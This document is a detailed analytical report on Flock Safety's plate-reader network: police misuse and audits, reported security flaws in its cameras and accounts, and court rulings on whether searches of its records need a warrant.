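The detection rates in this table are invented, apart from the ACLU's two hypothetical figures of 95% and 5%.

| Share of misusers caught (*d*) | Officers misusing Flock | Share of active users |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 95% | 48 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 50% | 92 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 20% | 230 | 1 in 610 |
| 5% | 920 | 1 in 150 |
| 1% | 4,600 | 1 in 30 |

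The first two rows now look very unlikely. By late November the Institute for Justice listed 86 cases of romantic stalking that named Flock, not counting other personal use. If most of those people had started searching before August, the Post's 46 cases were at most about half of the true number at the time. I would guess the real detection rate was well below 50%, because so many discoveries depended on a careless text message or a curious reporter, but there is no good way to measure it yet.

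The number of users is also uncertain. The cases go back several years, and more people have used Flock in that time than use it in a single month. Flock also refers to "hundreds of thousands of authorized users". If there are 300,000, the floor on the misuse rate would fall to about 1 in 6,500. But many of those people may rarely log in and so have had little opportunity to misuse the system.

Departmental audits may eventually give better estimates. *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026) reports that an audit of 115,578 searches in Atlanta flagged about 79 of them, or 0.07%, for further review. Some of the 79 may turn out to be legitimate, and the audit may have missed searches for which officers entered a false but plausible reason. The 0.07% also can't be compared directly with 1 in 3,000, because it is a share of searches, not officers,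 and one officer could have run many of the flagged searches.

### Why the number of cases jumped

Much of the jump after the summer of 2026 probably came from departments checking their logs. Croft links a series of investigations and arrests in Georgia to audits that followed the launch of Flock's tool. State investigators arrested Tracey Royston, a former Polk County officer, in August 2026 over searches she allegedly made in 2024 and 2025. An audit in DeKalb County led to the suspension of eight police employees.

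Press coverage must also have contributed to the rise in reported cases, because more victims now know what Flock is and more reporters are requesting logs. The number of officers misusing the system may also have risen as the network grew, but nobody can tell from the case counts how much of the rise is due to that and how much to better detection. If departments keep checking, the totals could continue to rise for a while even if officers have begun to misuse the system less.

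### Whether audits are enough

In Savannah, Georgia, six police employees lost their jobs in August after the audit software flagged possible misuse. Mayor Van Johnson said "the safeguards worked," but two of the fired officers had allegedly made about 400 searches each. The audit stopped them and gave prosecutors evidence, but only after they had been following people.

Langley has argued that officers will behave better if they know they will be held accountable. That is plausible, and an automatic lockout could stop a stalker after a few searches instead of hundreds. But deterrence works only if officers expect someone to check. Zahir allegedly searched for his child's mother thousands of times in early 2026, continuing even after she obtained a protective order against him.

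An audit also depends on the department that carries it out. The Institute for Justice (2026), citing its Norfolk lawsuit, argues that audits achieve little when the people responsible for them are understaffed. Making the tool mandatory would help, because software can sort the searches, but supervisors would still have to investigate the alerts and be willing to act on them. Departments don't always take simpler precautions either. Andrae Wright allegedly used the Effingham County sheriff's Flock system more than 60 times in three weeks after he stopped working there.

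Chuck Wexler, director of the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank, expects department policy to help more than changes by Flock. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice objects that police would still decide whom to search for and when. He wants a judge to approve searches in advance, which would not depend on anyone reading the logs afterwards.

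## Security weaknesses in the cameras and servers

Since 2025, researchers and hackers have found weaknesses that could let someone log in with an officer's stolen password, break into a camera or open a page that Flock left unprotected. Audits and case numbers do little against these intrusions because they are designed to restrain people who log in under their own names.

| Where the weakness lay | Who found it, and when | What an intruder could reach | Status in early December 2026 |
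|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside devices | Jon Gaines, from late 2024; the hacker group stegan0gram, September 2026 | The software and some of the images on one device | Partly fixed |
| Condor video feeds | Benn Jordan, December 2025 | Live video, 30 days of recordings and some settings on at least 60 cameras | Fixed in December 2025 |
| Customer accounts | Several researchers and two members of Congress, by November 2025 | Everything the account's owner can search | Depends partly on each customer |
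| Server logs | A security researcher, November 2025 | Logs from Flock's servers | Fixed in December 2025 |

### The device on the pole

In early 2025, Gaines, a security professional who publishes as GainSec, told Flock about flaws in its equipment. That November, he compiled his work in a white paper with 51 findings, according to SimeonOnSecurity. The paper covered plate readers, microphone units, processing boxes and Flock's Android apps.

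Some devices had hard-coded credentials, which are passwords or keys that the manufacturer writes into the software. Anyone who extracts one from a single device may be able to use it on others. Some devices stored code without encryption, and some had an active debugging interface, which engineers use for testing and an intruder can use to take control.

Jordan demonstrated several of these flaws with Gaines in a November 2025 video. Engadget reports that, with physical access to a camera, they gained full control of it and could have installed malware. Such control lets an intruder read any unencrypted data on the device and change its software.

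Flock registered flaws in its products with the CVE system, a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47823* (2025), an entry published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a hard-coded password in the plate readers and rates its severity as low, at 2.2 out of 10. Radical Notion's *Flock Safety Vulnerabilities* counts 15 entries for Flock products, with an average score of 5.6. None of the 15 is on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

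Flock Safety (2025) replied to the white paper that exploiting the flaws would require physical access to a device and "intimate knowledge of internal device hardware". Needing physical access makes it hard to attack thousands of cameras from abroad, but individual cameras are much easier to reach because they hang on poles beside public roads. Privacy Guides' *Ben Jordan Exposes Severe Security Vulnerabilities in Flock Surveillance Cameras* (2025) reports that the cameras connect to Wi-Fi networks with preset names, so some attacks might only require being nearby.

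Chris Castaldo, Flock's chief information security officer, wrote in March 2026 that the camera Gaines tested had never gone to a customer or received the usual updates. In *Flock Safety Cybersecurity* (2026), he called Gaines's findings "legitimate" but said that all were of low severity and that connecting the camera to Flock's servers would have fixed most of them.

### The camera that hackers took down

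In September 2026, stegan0gram's copy of a working camera let outsiders check that argument. The hackers found an encryption key in an unencrypted part of the camera's storage. *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the key unlocked much of the video and many of the still images. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted, but encryption does little to protect the rest if a thief gets the key along with the camera.

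The camera had photographed 50,200 vehicles in 21 days. Flock said in 2025 that images stay on a device only briefly after upload. If each of the 27,321 recovered clips shows a different vehicle from those three weeks, the camera still held video of more than half the vehicles it had photographed. TechSpot also reported a figure of 1.6 million images, which is less certain because Cox took a similar figure from logs of what the camera had generated. The hackers may not have been able to open that many.

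In *Flock cameras are riddled with security vulnerabilities and hard-coded credentials*, Lee (2026) examined the copied files. The camera ran Android 8.1, which Google released in 2017 and stopped supporting in 2021. Its listed security patches ended in June 2018, although Flock built this version of the software in June 2025. Lee names publicly known flaws that would probably let a malicious program take over the camera, but he had no device to test them on.

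An old patch date doesn't prove that every flaw found since then is still open. Flock says it writes its own security fixes for this version of Android, a practice called backporting. Van Pelt of Have I Been Flocked objects that Flock can't fix some of the code itself, because it belongs to the chipmaker Qualcomm and isn't public. Van Pelt writes in *Trust Me, Bro* that Qualcomm last issued a security update for the chip in 2020. This camera was in service, so Flock can't explain its old operating system by saying the camera was never deployed.

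Lee also found a hard-coded key to Flock's servers in a library that 19 of the camera's 20 Flock apps share. The camera uses the key to request its own login details. Lee presumes the key would work for any Flock camera, but he didn't try it because connecting without permission is illegal. If he is right, a flaw in one camera could let someone impersonate others. That wouldn't necessarily let an intruder search the police database, because a camera only needs to send images.

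Flock said it had received no report through its official process and didn't have enough detail to assess the claims.

### What Flock has fixed on its devices

Later that month Flock published a summary of a security test by Bishop Fox, a firm it had hired. The testers worked from January to March 2026 with access to all of Flock's source code. *Flock Security Testing 2026* (Castaldo, 2026) reports that they found 36 issues and that Flock had fixed 24 of them, including two critical and seven high-severity ones.

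The summary's totals don't match its severity categories, which contain only 28 issues, eight fewer than the stated total. They also mark 25 issues as fixed, one more than the stated total. The missing eight may be minor risks that Flock chose to accept, but this doesn't explain the extra fix. Only customers can download the full report. Van Pelt also points out that a Bishop Fox board member co-founded another organisation with Castaldo. That connection is a reason to want a report that outsiders can check, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

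At least one known weakness will remain because Flock decided not to replace its first-generation Falcon plate readers, which run Android 8.1. The company says it will keep patching them. Flock only partly fixed two other medium-severity issues in September. Castaldo's summary doesn't mention the server key that Lee had described a few days earlier.

Flock has also added Secure Boot to its older plate readers. It checks at each stage of start-up that the software comes from a trusted source, so a thief can't simply start the camera with altered software. Castaldo says this fixes the flaw that let people who stole older cameras access the stored images. But Secure Boot doesn't encrypt anything itself, so its protection of the images also depends on where Flock keeps the encryption key.

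### The open Condor feeds

In December 2025 Jordan discovered that anyone who found the right web pages could watch live video from dozens of Condors without a username or password. He told Gaines and 404 Media, which counted at least 60 exposed cameras. Engadget reports Jordan's count as at least 70.

Visitors could also download 30 days of recordings, change settings, read log files and run diagnostics. A 404 Media reporter confirmed that the feeds were live by standing in front of a camera in Bakersfield and watching the video on a phone. Jordan said he had identified specific people by combining footage from the feeds with public information.

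Flock Safety's *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025), published the day after 404 Media's article, describes a fault in "a very small number" of Condors that the company had already corrected. Castaldo later explained that a mobile phone carrier had moved the cameras from a private network to the public one. This exposed a diagnostic page meant for technicians. Flock has since added a login to the page and set up a check for similar network changes.

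The carrier's mistake exposed the video only because the page had no password. Van Pelt argues that the carrier's own employees could have opened the page even before the mistake. Castaldo writes that the exposure lasted "a short amount of time", but gives no dates and doesn't say how many people watched.

Flock denies that the page allowed "camera control", while 404 Media reports that visitors could change settings. Both could be true if visitors could change technical settings but not aim the camera. Castaldo says nobody could delete or alter recorded video.

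The exposed cameras let people replay the past 30 days or watch a playground from another state without anyone noticing, which a person standing on the pavement can't do. This weakens the company's other defence, that the cameras showed only what anyone could see from a public place. OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classes the case as an incident and not just a hazard, partly because the footage included unattended children.

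### Stolen and shared logins

In November 2025, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, to investigate Flock for not requiring police to use multi-factor authentication (MFA). MFA requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password isn't enough to log in.

The Record's *Lawmakers ask FTC to probe Flock Safety’s cybersecurity practices* reports that hackers had stolen at least 35 Flock customer accounts, according to data the lawmakers cited from a cybersecurity company. 404 Media's *Flock Logins Exposed In Malware Infections* reports that a researcher found Flock accounts for sale on a Russian cybercrime forum. 404 Media's reporters also found government users' Flock logins among data stolen by infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords.

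Wyden also cites several documented cases of password sharing. Multi-factor authentication makes sharing less convenient but can't prevent it, because an officer can read the login code out to a colleague.

Flock could have made the stolen passwords much less useful by requiring multi-factor authentication (MFA), though it isn't to blame for malware on an officer's computer. The company said in November 2025 that about 3% of its police customers didn't use MFA. With 5,000 police customers, that would be about 150 agencies.

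The other 97% weren't fully protected either. Hackers can get around the types of MFA that Flock supported, according to *Wyden, Krishnamoorthi Urge FTC to Investigate Surveillance Tech Company*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office. An officer who types a password into a fake login page can be tricked into typing the code there too. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key, check that the website is genuine, but Flock didn't offer them natively. Castaldo's posts of March and September 2026 don't mention making MFA compulsory for police or adding a phishing-resistant version.

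### Why a stolen login reaches further than a stolen camera

The hackers got about three weeks of traffic data from one location by stealing a camera. To cover a city this way, they would have had to take down every camera in it. Someone with a login can search records from many places at once without physical access to any camera. Morales, the officer in Menasha, searched as many as 92,702 cameras at a time with his ordinary police account.

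Sharing also makes each town depend on other people's passwords. In Alpharetta, Georgia, more than 2,000 organisations had access to the city's Flock records, Cox reports, citing Wired. Suppose each of 2,000 organisations has a 0.1% chance of having a stolen login that still works, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them does is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{2000}\approx0.86$$

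The 0.1% is an invented figure, used to illustrate how even a small risk at each organisation can become a large one for the city. Even if Alpharetta protected its own accounts perfectly, a hacker could still reach its records through a police department on the other side of the country.

An intruder who uses an officer's stolen login is also hard to spot, because the audit log would record the searches under the officer's name, with whatever reason the intruder typed. Audit Assistance might flag a login at an odd hour, but a supervisor would probably suspect the officer first.

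### Flock's own servers

In November 2025 a security researcher found that anyone could read logs from Flock's servers without logging in. The company fixed the flaw in December, according to Mazurov (2026) in *Flock Wants the Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline*.

404 Media reported that Flock also left training materials for its overseas image labellers open to the public, along with a panel that tracked their work. The OS Investigate prompts leaked in a similar way. In both cases, Flock put internal material where outsiders could find it, though revealing how the company works is less serious than leaking plate reads.

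Joshua Michael, a cybersecurity researcher, archived a snapshot of Flock's records of its device locations in December 2025 and published a map based on it in September 2026. The map shows about 300,000 devices, including more than 170,000 cameras and 27,000 microphone units, according to Bot Mutiny's *Flock Surveillance Map by Researcher Shows About 300,000 Devices, Draws Takedown Bid* (2026), which summarises Mazurov's article.

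That is far more than the 120,000 cameras Flock claimed in summer 2026, and more than the volunteers' maps suggested. Some of the records may be for cameras that Flock had removed or not yet installed. But if most of the 170,000 were in use, the estimate of 110,000 to 120,000 is much too low. The total of 300,000 devices also helps explain the audit log entries for searches of 257,806 devices.

### Has Flock had a data breach?

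Flock has denied being hacked, though its wording has varied. A handout that Flock gave to a Wisconsin city states that the company's platform "has never been hacked". Flock's *What Makes a Public Safety Platform Secure?* (2026) makes the narrower claim that its "cloud platform has not been hacked".

People often confuse vulnerabilities, exposures and breaches. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit. An exposure leaves data open to people who shouldn't have it, whether or not anyone looks at it. In a breach, someone obtains data without authorisation.

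Gaines found vulnerabilities, while the open server logs were an exposure. The Condor case began as an exposure and became a breach in the ordinary sense when strangers watched and downloaded the video. Stegan0gram's copying of the stolen camera was also a breach, limited to one device. The stolen passwords were a breach of customers' accounts, although the reports don't show what, if anything, a thief searched for with them.

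The narrow claim fits the evidence so far, since nobody has shown that an intruder broke into the central database of plate reads. A former Secret Service cybercrime expert agreed that the camera theft didn't seem to have compromised the wider cloud network, according to *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

But Van Pelt (2026) objects in *Has Flock Been Hacked?* that this claim leaves out hardware flaws, network exposures and the misuse of access. A thief with an officer's password can read the same records without hacking the platform. Flock's statement about the Condors, that "no sensitive or confidential information was accessed or accessible", is much harder to defend, since reporters and researchers had watched children on a playground through the open feeds.

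### How Flock has treated researchers

Flock's tone towards Gaines changed. In November 2025 it wrote that he had been in contact throughout his work and that it had registered the vulnerabilities he found. By March 2026, Castaldo was accusing him, without naming him, of "illicitly acquired" hardware, namely the camera, and of declining to join the company's bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reporting flaws. Castaldo offers no evidence that anyone broke the law to get the camera. Van Pelt replies that buying hardware is legal, but doesn't document how Gaines got it either.

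Castaldo also accused Jordan's video of claiming to have "hacked 80,000 Flock cameras". But according to van Pelt's transcript, Jordan said that there were over 80,000 of the cameras and that "we got some and we hacked them".

Flock has a fairer complaint about Jordan, who publicised the open Condor feeds without first telling the company. Researchers normally give a company time to fix a flaw before they publicise it. Van Pelt defends Jordan by saying that Flock told customers nothing about Gaines's findings for eight months, and that Iowa's public safety department confirmed it had received no notice. But Flock published a security advisory in May 2025, and the CVE entry for the hard-coded password appeared in June, so Van Pelt's criticism holds only for direct notices to customers.

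Langley went further in a December 2025 email to a Virginia police chief. He wrote that Flock and the police were "under coordinated attack" by activists who wanted to "normalize lawlessness", according to WPTV. Engadget treats this as a smear on security researchers, including Jordan. The quoted passage doesn't name any researchers, but Langley sent the email in the same month as the Condor discovery.

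Soon after Michael's map appeared, a company claiming to act for Flock alleged a trademark violation and asked for the site's removal. Hughes (2026) reports in *Flock Forces Website Showing Camera Locations To Shut Down, Because 'Transparency Matters'* that the site was offline by 29 September, though the Internet Archive had kept a copy. Trademark law protects brand names, not the locations of cameras, though Flock has a legitimate worry that vandals could use such a map.

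In October 2026 Flock gained the authority to issue entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. This could get flaws in its products listed sooner, but it also gives the company more say over how they are described. Researchers will have to watch whether Flock publishes serious flaws as readily as minor ones.

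## Whether a search of the records needs a warrant

If police needed a warrant, a judge would have to approve each search in advance. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans "unreasonable searches and seizures", but federal courts disagree about whether that covers searches of Flock's records. In October 2026 a judge in Oklahoma ruled that a deputy had needed a warrant to look up a month of a car's movements. In November a judge in Alabama rejected the Oklahoma judge's reasoning.

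The legal meaning of "search" is narrower than the everyday one. An officer who types a plate number into Flock conducts a search under the Fourth Amendment only if he intrudes on something the Amendment protects. If he does, he normally needs a warrant, which a judge may issue only on probable cause (good reason to expect evidence of a crime). The warrant must also describe precisely what police may look for. If looking up a car isn't a search, the Amendment doesn't limit it.

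### How the law on tracking developed

Courts once asked mainly whether police had physically intruded on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth. The Supreme Court held that this was a search even though the agents never entered the booth. Courts still use the test from Justice Harlan's separate opinion, which requires that the person expected privacy and that society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

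*United States v. Knotts* (1983) applied the test to driving. Police had hidden a radio beeper in a drum of chemicals and followed its signal to a cabin. The Court held that this wasn't a search. A driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in his movements "from one place to another", because anyone could watch where he goes. But the justices left open whether "dragnet type law enforcement practices" would be different.

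In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed it for four weeks. The majority called this a search because attaching the device was a trespass. Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* gives the majority's reason, but five justices agreed in separate opinions that tracking someone for that long invades privacy even without a trespass. Their view matters more for a camera, which never touches the car.

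The Court adopted that view in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a 5–4 decision about the location records that mobile phone companies keep. Police had obtained 12,898 location points for one robbery suspect, about 101 a day. The Court held that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", including those in public. Police could rarely afford to follow anyone for months, but phone records let them trace anybody's movements cheaply, even for dates in the past.

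Three years later the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, Maryland and three other states, applied *Carpenter* to aerial surveillance in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*. Planes had photographed about 90% of Baltimore for around 12 hours a day, and police kept the images for 45 days. People appeared only as blurred dots, but a narrow majority held that police needed a warrant to look at the images because officers could use other evidence to identify the people in them.

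### When many sightings reveal more than one

The privacy side relies on the aggregation argument, which lawyers also call the mosaic theory: many facts, each open to public view, can together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Police learn almost nothing from one record of a car near a hospital on a Tuesday morning. But if the car passes the same camera every third Tuesday at nine and heads home at three, the driver may be having chemotherapy. A passer-by wouldn't discover this, because nobody stands at the same corner for months and remembers every plate.

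Critics reply that if one photograph of a car on a public street isn't a search, combining fifty of them isn't one either. In Stanford Law School's recorded lecture *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, the law professor Orin Kerr points out that connecting information used to count as good police work. He sees two coherent rules for plate readers. Either using them is always a search, or using them on public roads never is. He says most people will want a rule in between, but any such rule is awkward for judges to apply.

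There is a decent reply to critics of the aggregation argument. Cost used to limit how much police could follow people, and a camera network removes that limit without changing what any single officer may look at. This explains why scale should matter, but judges would still have to decide how many sightings are too many.

### Counting cameras in Massachusetts and Norfolk

Whether police need a warrant may depend on the number of cameras. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), police had used plate readers on the two bridges to Cape Cod to follow a suspected drug dealer's trips. The highest court in Massachusetts held that four cameras at two fixed places recorded too little to invade his privacy. It added that looking up the stored records would be a search if there were enough cameras in enough locations, but it didn't say how many would be enough.

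Kerr objects that a rule like this encourages police to stay just short of what would require a warrant. Such a rule is also hard to apply when a town with few cameras of its own can search a national network.

Norfolk, Virginia, has 176 Flock cameras, compared with the four cameras police had on the Cape Cod bridges. In June 2024 a state trial judge there excluded Flock evidence from a robbery case because police had no warrant. That October the Institute for Justice sued the city in federal court on behalf of two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington. Judge Mark Davis let the case proceed in February 2025 because the complaint plausibly described a dragnet. After seeing the evidence, he ruled for the city on 27 January 2026.

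*Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, gives unusually detailed figures on what a city's cameras record. In four and a half months, they photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. SlashGear gives a somewhat higher figure, apparently for Schmidt, of 526 in four months. The city argued that the totals included duplicates taken seconds apart, while the residents argued that the totals left out partial reads of the plate.

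On an average day, the cameras captured each car's full plate two or three times. Sightings of the same car on the same day averaged 3.5 miles apart for Schmidt and 2.5 miles for Arrington, with 45 to 50 minutes between them. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Support of Their Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the City of Norfolk stressed how little of its road network it watches. It has 75 camera clusters for more than nine million feet of road, or about one for every 23 miles of road.

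The share of trips that pass a camera is probably higher than the share of roads that have one. Norfolk put its cameras at busy intersections, near motorway ramps and on the main routes in and out of the city, and it considered how easily a criminal could avoid them. A driver who lives on a street without a camera can still pass one on most trips.

Davis nevertheless thought the gaps were decisive. According to The Record, he reasoned that the data doesn't show where trips start and end or where drivers stop on the way. The Baltimore planes, by contrast, could follow a dot from one door to another in daylight. Davis accepted that plate readers could become too intrusive, but concluded that Norfolk's had not yet done so.

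The residents appealed, and in April their lawyers took the case to the Fourth Circuit in *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026). Because that court decided the Baltimore case, its judges will have to explain whether a set of fixed cameras is more like Baltimore's planes or ordinary security cameras. In a supporting brief, the ACLU (2026) and the EFF argue that even "local" systems belong to one vast network. In *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, the Policing Project (2026) also urges the court to treat the city's use of the cameras as a search.

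The network argument is weaker in Norfolk than it would be in most places because, since July 2025, state law has allowed the city to share its Flock data only with other agencies in Virginia.

### What *Chatrie* changed

Five months after the Norfolk ruling, the Supreme Court decided another location case from Virginia. A man had robbed a credit union of $195,000 in 2019, and police had no suspect. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users. Police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google named those three, including Okello Chatrie.

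On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's Location History data from Google. The service had logged each phone's location about every two minutes, to within around 20 metres. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but preferred to base it on property rights, and three justices dissented.

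The government had argued that two hours of data were too little to matter. Kagan replied that the Fourth Amendment doesn't start to apply only once an intrusion "goes too far". She wrote that this made all the more sense where police can pick out the short period they want from "an all-encompassing database". Whether this reasoning helps drivers or police depends on whether a plate database is all-encompassing.

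The Court didn't decide whether the geofence warrant was valid. It sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, which has since scheduled a hearing, according to *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (Mealey's, 2026). The appeals court can also reconsider whether to allow the evidence under the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use the results of an unlawful search if police reasonably believed it was lawful.

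### The split over plate readers

Before *Chatrie*, police won nearly every federal case about plate readers, usually because they had looked at only a few sightings. A ruling from northern Ohio, which the legal blog post *N.D.Ohio* reproduces, lists earlier cases that involved two images, three locations or "five or six" results. The largest record for a single car seems to be 106 results from 33 places over four and a half months.

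Some judges who ruled for police were still uneasy. In *United States v. Martin*, a 2024 case about Flock cameras in Richmond, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia warned against relying on its result as the technology grows. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the matter "a close and difficult constitutional question".

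The first federal ruling on Flock after *Chatrie* again favoured police. In *United States v. Riley*, officers investigating two kidnappings searched the Flock cameras of two California cities and got four photographs from each. The court found that officers could infer part of the defendant's route, but couldn't reconstruct his complete journeys or learn about his private life (decision quoted in Kerr, *Use of Flock Cameras Is Not a Fourth Amendment "Search"*, Reason, 2026).

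Melisa Kyle's case in Oklahoma had the opposite outcome. In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, saw her change lanes without signalling. Her car had a California plate, so he looked it up in Flock's national database and found that she had travelled widely in the past month. He stopped her, questioned her about her trips and searched the car, where he found a large amount of methamphetamine.

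Judge Sara Hill excluded the drugs from evidence. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hill conceded Flock records are less detailed than phone records. But she wrote that phones also move through public places "where people can see you in plain view", and the Supreme Court had still protected their records. Alaniz had obtained more than fifty sightings in several states without suspecting Kyle of anything beyond bad driving.

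Hill's ruling seems to be the first by a federal court to require a warrant for a plate reader search. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told Smalley that no court had required one before, but the state judge in Norfolk did so in 2024.

The Alabama defendant, whom prosecutors accuse of taking a minor across state lines for sex, tried to use Hill's decision, but Judge Bill Lewis found it unpersuasive (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Lewis relied on *Knotts* and described each read as a snapshot of a car at one moment. In almost the same words as the judge in *Martin*, he also refused to speculate about what Flock might be able to do in future.

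| Case | What police used | How much it recorded | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* (1983) | Radio beeper | One trip | No |
| *Jones* (2012) | GPS tracker on a car | Four weeks | Yes |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone company records | About 101 points a day | Yes |
| *Beautiful Struggle* (2021) | Planes | Most of a city, about 12 hours a day | Yes |
| *Schmidt* (January 2026) | 176 plate readers | Two or three reads a day per car | No |
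| *Chatrie* (June 2026) | Google location data | A point about every two minutes, for up to two hours | Yes |
| *Riley* (September 2026) | Plate readers in two cities | Four photographs from each | No |
| *Kyle* (October 2026) | National plate database | More than 50 sightings in a month | Yes |

*Riley* and *Kyle* could both be right if the need for a warrant depends on how much police learned. Eight photographs from two kidnapping investigations reveal much less than a month of travel. But that approach fits badly with *Chatrie*, in which the Court refused to let the answer depend on quantity. The Alabama ruling conflicts with *Kyle* more directly, because Lewis considered and rejected Hill's reasoning.

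Flock says that *Kyle* "goes against the overwhelming weight of authority" and expects a higher court to overturn it. The company is right about the number of rulings, but most of them came before *Chatrie* and so carry less weight now. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, sees the courts moving toward requiring a warrant. His title is too strong for the federal courts, since *Riley* had already gone against his view and the Alabama decision did the same two weeks after his article.

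Appeals courts may soon narrow the disagreement. The Eleventh Circuit, whose rulings bind Alabama's federal courts, heard a plate reader case on 29 July, and the Fifth Circuit heard one in early October. Bilyk (2026), in *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate*, reported in September that the federal appeals court in Chicago was about to consider Illinois's cameras.

### An average of 69 sightings a month

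Some arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much Flock records about an ordinary car. The network makes about 20 billion reads a month, and Americans have registered roughly 290 million vehicles:

$$\frac{20{,}000{,}000{,}000}{290{,}000{,}000}\approx69$$

That is about 2.3 reads a day for each vehicle, close to what the experts measured in Norfolk. Over a month, it is also more than the fifty or so sightings in the *Kyle* case. If fifty sightings in a month are enough to require a warrant, a search for the "average" car would need one too.

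But few cars are read close to the average of 69 times a month. Suppose 70% of vehicles are rarely driven or are in places with few cameras, and Flock reads each of them ten times a month. The other 30% would then have to average about 207 reads a month, or nearly seven a day. The records would reveal little about most drivers but would show the daily routines of a large minority, so a court that relied on the national average would misjudge both groups.

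The average also doesn't show how many cameras the reads came from. Sixty-nine reads from one camera on the way to work show little more than a commute, while the same number from forty cameras could show where someone worships, shops and spends the night. Duplicates and misread plates inflate the count, and different cameras on the same corner can record one trip twice.

Raw counts also exaggerate how much more phone data reveals than Flock's data does. Google's service logged around 720 points a day, about 300 times Flock's average. But if the phone stayed at home for 22 hours, 660 of those points would show the same house. Only the other 60 would cover time on the road, when a plate reader could record the car. Phone data still reveals more, because the stationary points show which clinic or house a person visited, while a plate reader usually shows only the road that leads there.

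### How long the records last

Norfolk keeps reads for 21 days, down from 30 before the state law changed. At the national average, that would be about 48 reads per car. Keeping reads for seven days, as Flock recommends, would leave about 16 per car, and keeping them for a year would leave more than 800.

The government can fairly argue that a database that deletes its records after three weeks holds far less than the months of records in *Carpenter*. *Chatrie* weakens this argument, since two hours of records were enough there. Police can still reply that those two hours came from a nearly complete record, whereas two hours of Flock data may contain one photograph or none. After *Chatrie*, the gaps in the data are a better defence than the short retention period. Retention limits also don't apply to copies, and Norfolk's officers can download reads and keep them for longer.

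### Collecting a read and looking it up

Collecting everyone's reads and looking up one car raise different legal problems.

In the Norfolk case, Davis allowed Schmidt and Arrington to challenge only the collection of records, because the police department had never looked up their cars outside the lawsuit and they couldn't show that it was likely to. Ordinary drivers who want to challenge warrantless lookups in federal court have to show a real threat that police will look them up, which is hard because the searches normally happen without their knowledge. Most challenges to lookups come from criminal defendants, who learn about the search because prosecutors use it against them.

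It is also harder to win the argument that collecting plate reads is itself a search. An officer may write down plates from a street corner, and states require drivers to display them so that others can identify the car. If a court did call collection a search, no ordinary warrant could authorise it, because no judge could find probable cause against everyone who drives past. The cameras would probably have to come down or keep only reads that match a hot list.

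Requiring a warrant only for lookups would be less drastic, and the Supreme Court's phone-location cases point towards that rule. In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the search happened when police obtained the records, not when a company created them. The plaintiffs' best response is that a company collected the data in those cases for its own business, while in Norfolk the police themselves decided to record everyone.

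### Cameras that belong to a company

Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as the phone numbers they dial. The Court refused to apply the doctrine to phone locations in *Carpenter* and again in *Chatrie*. The doctrine fits plate readers even less well, because a driver who passes a camera has no account with Flock and hasn't agreed to anything.

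Flock's ownership of the equipment also shouldn't help police much in arguing that they don't need a warrant, if they lease the cameras and control the searches. The Fourth Circuit treated Baltimore's aerial surveillance programme as the police department's even though a private contractor flew the planes.

The government has a better argument that it needs no warrant when the cameras belong to private customers. Norfolk police can see reads from 43 cameras that other owners run in the city. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not a shop or a homeowners' association, and an owner may normally give police a photograph of the street. The argument is strong when one owner hands over one photograph, but it weakens when owners leave a permanent connection open and police search all their cameras at once.

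Kagan compared Location History to a personal journal because users look up their own past trips in it. Drivers have no similar claim to Flock's photographs, which also favours the government. Under Gorsuch's property approach, drivers might have no case.

### The San Jose suits

Lawyers in California have avoided some of these difficulties by relying on the state constitution, which can protect more than the federal one. Two non-profit groups, SIREN and CAIR California, sued San Jose on 18 November 2025, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *SIREN, et al. v. City of San Jose, et al.* They object to police looking up drivers without a warrant. The EFF, which represents them with the ACLU of Northern California, bases the claim on California's ban on unreasonable searches and its separate guarantee of privacy.

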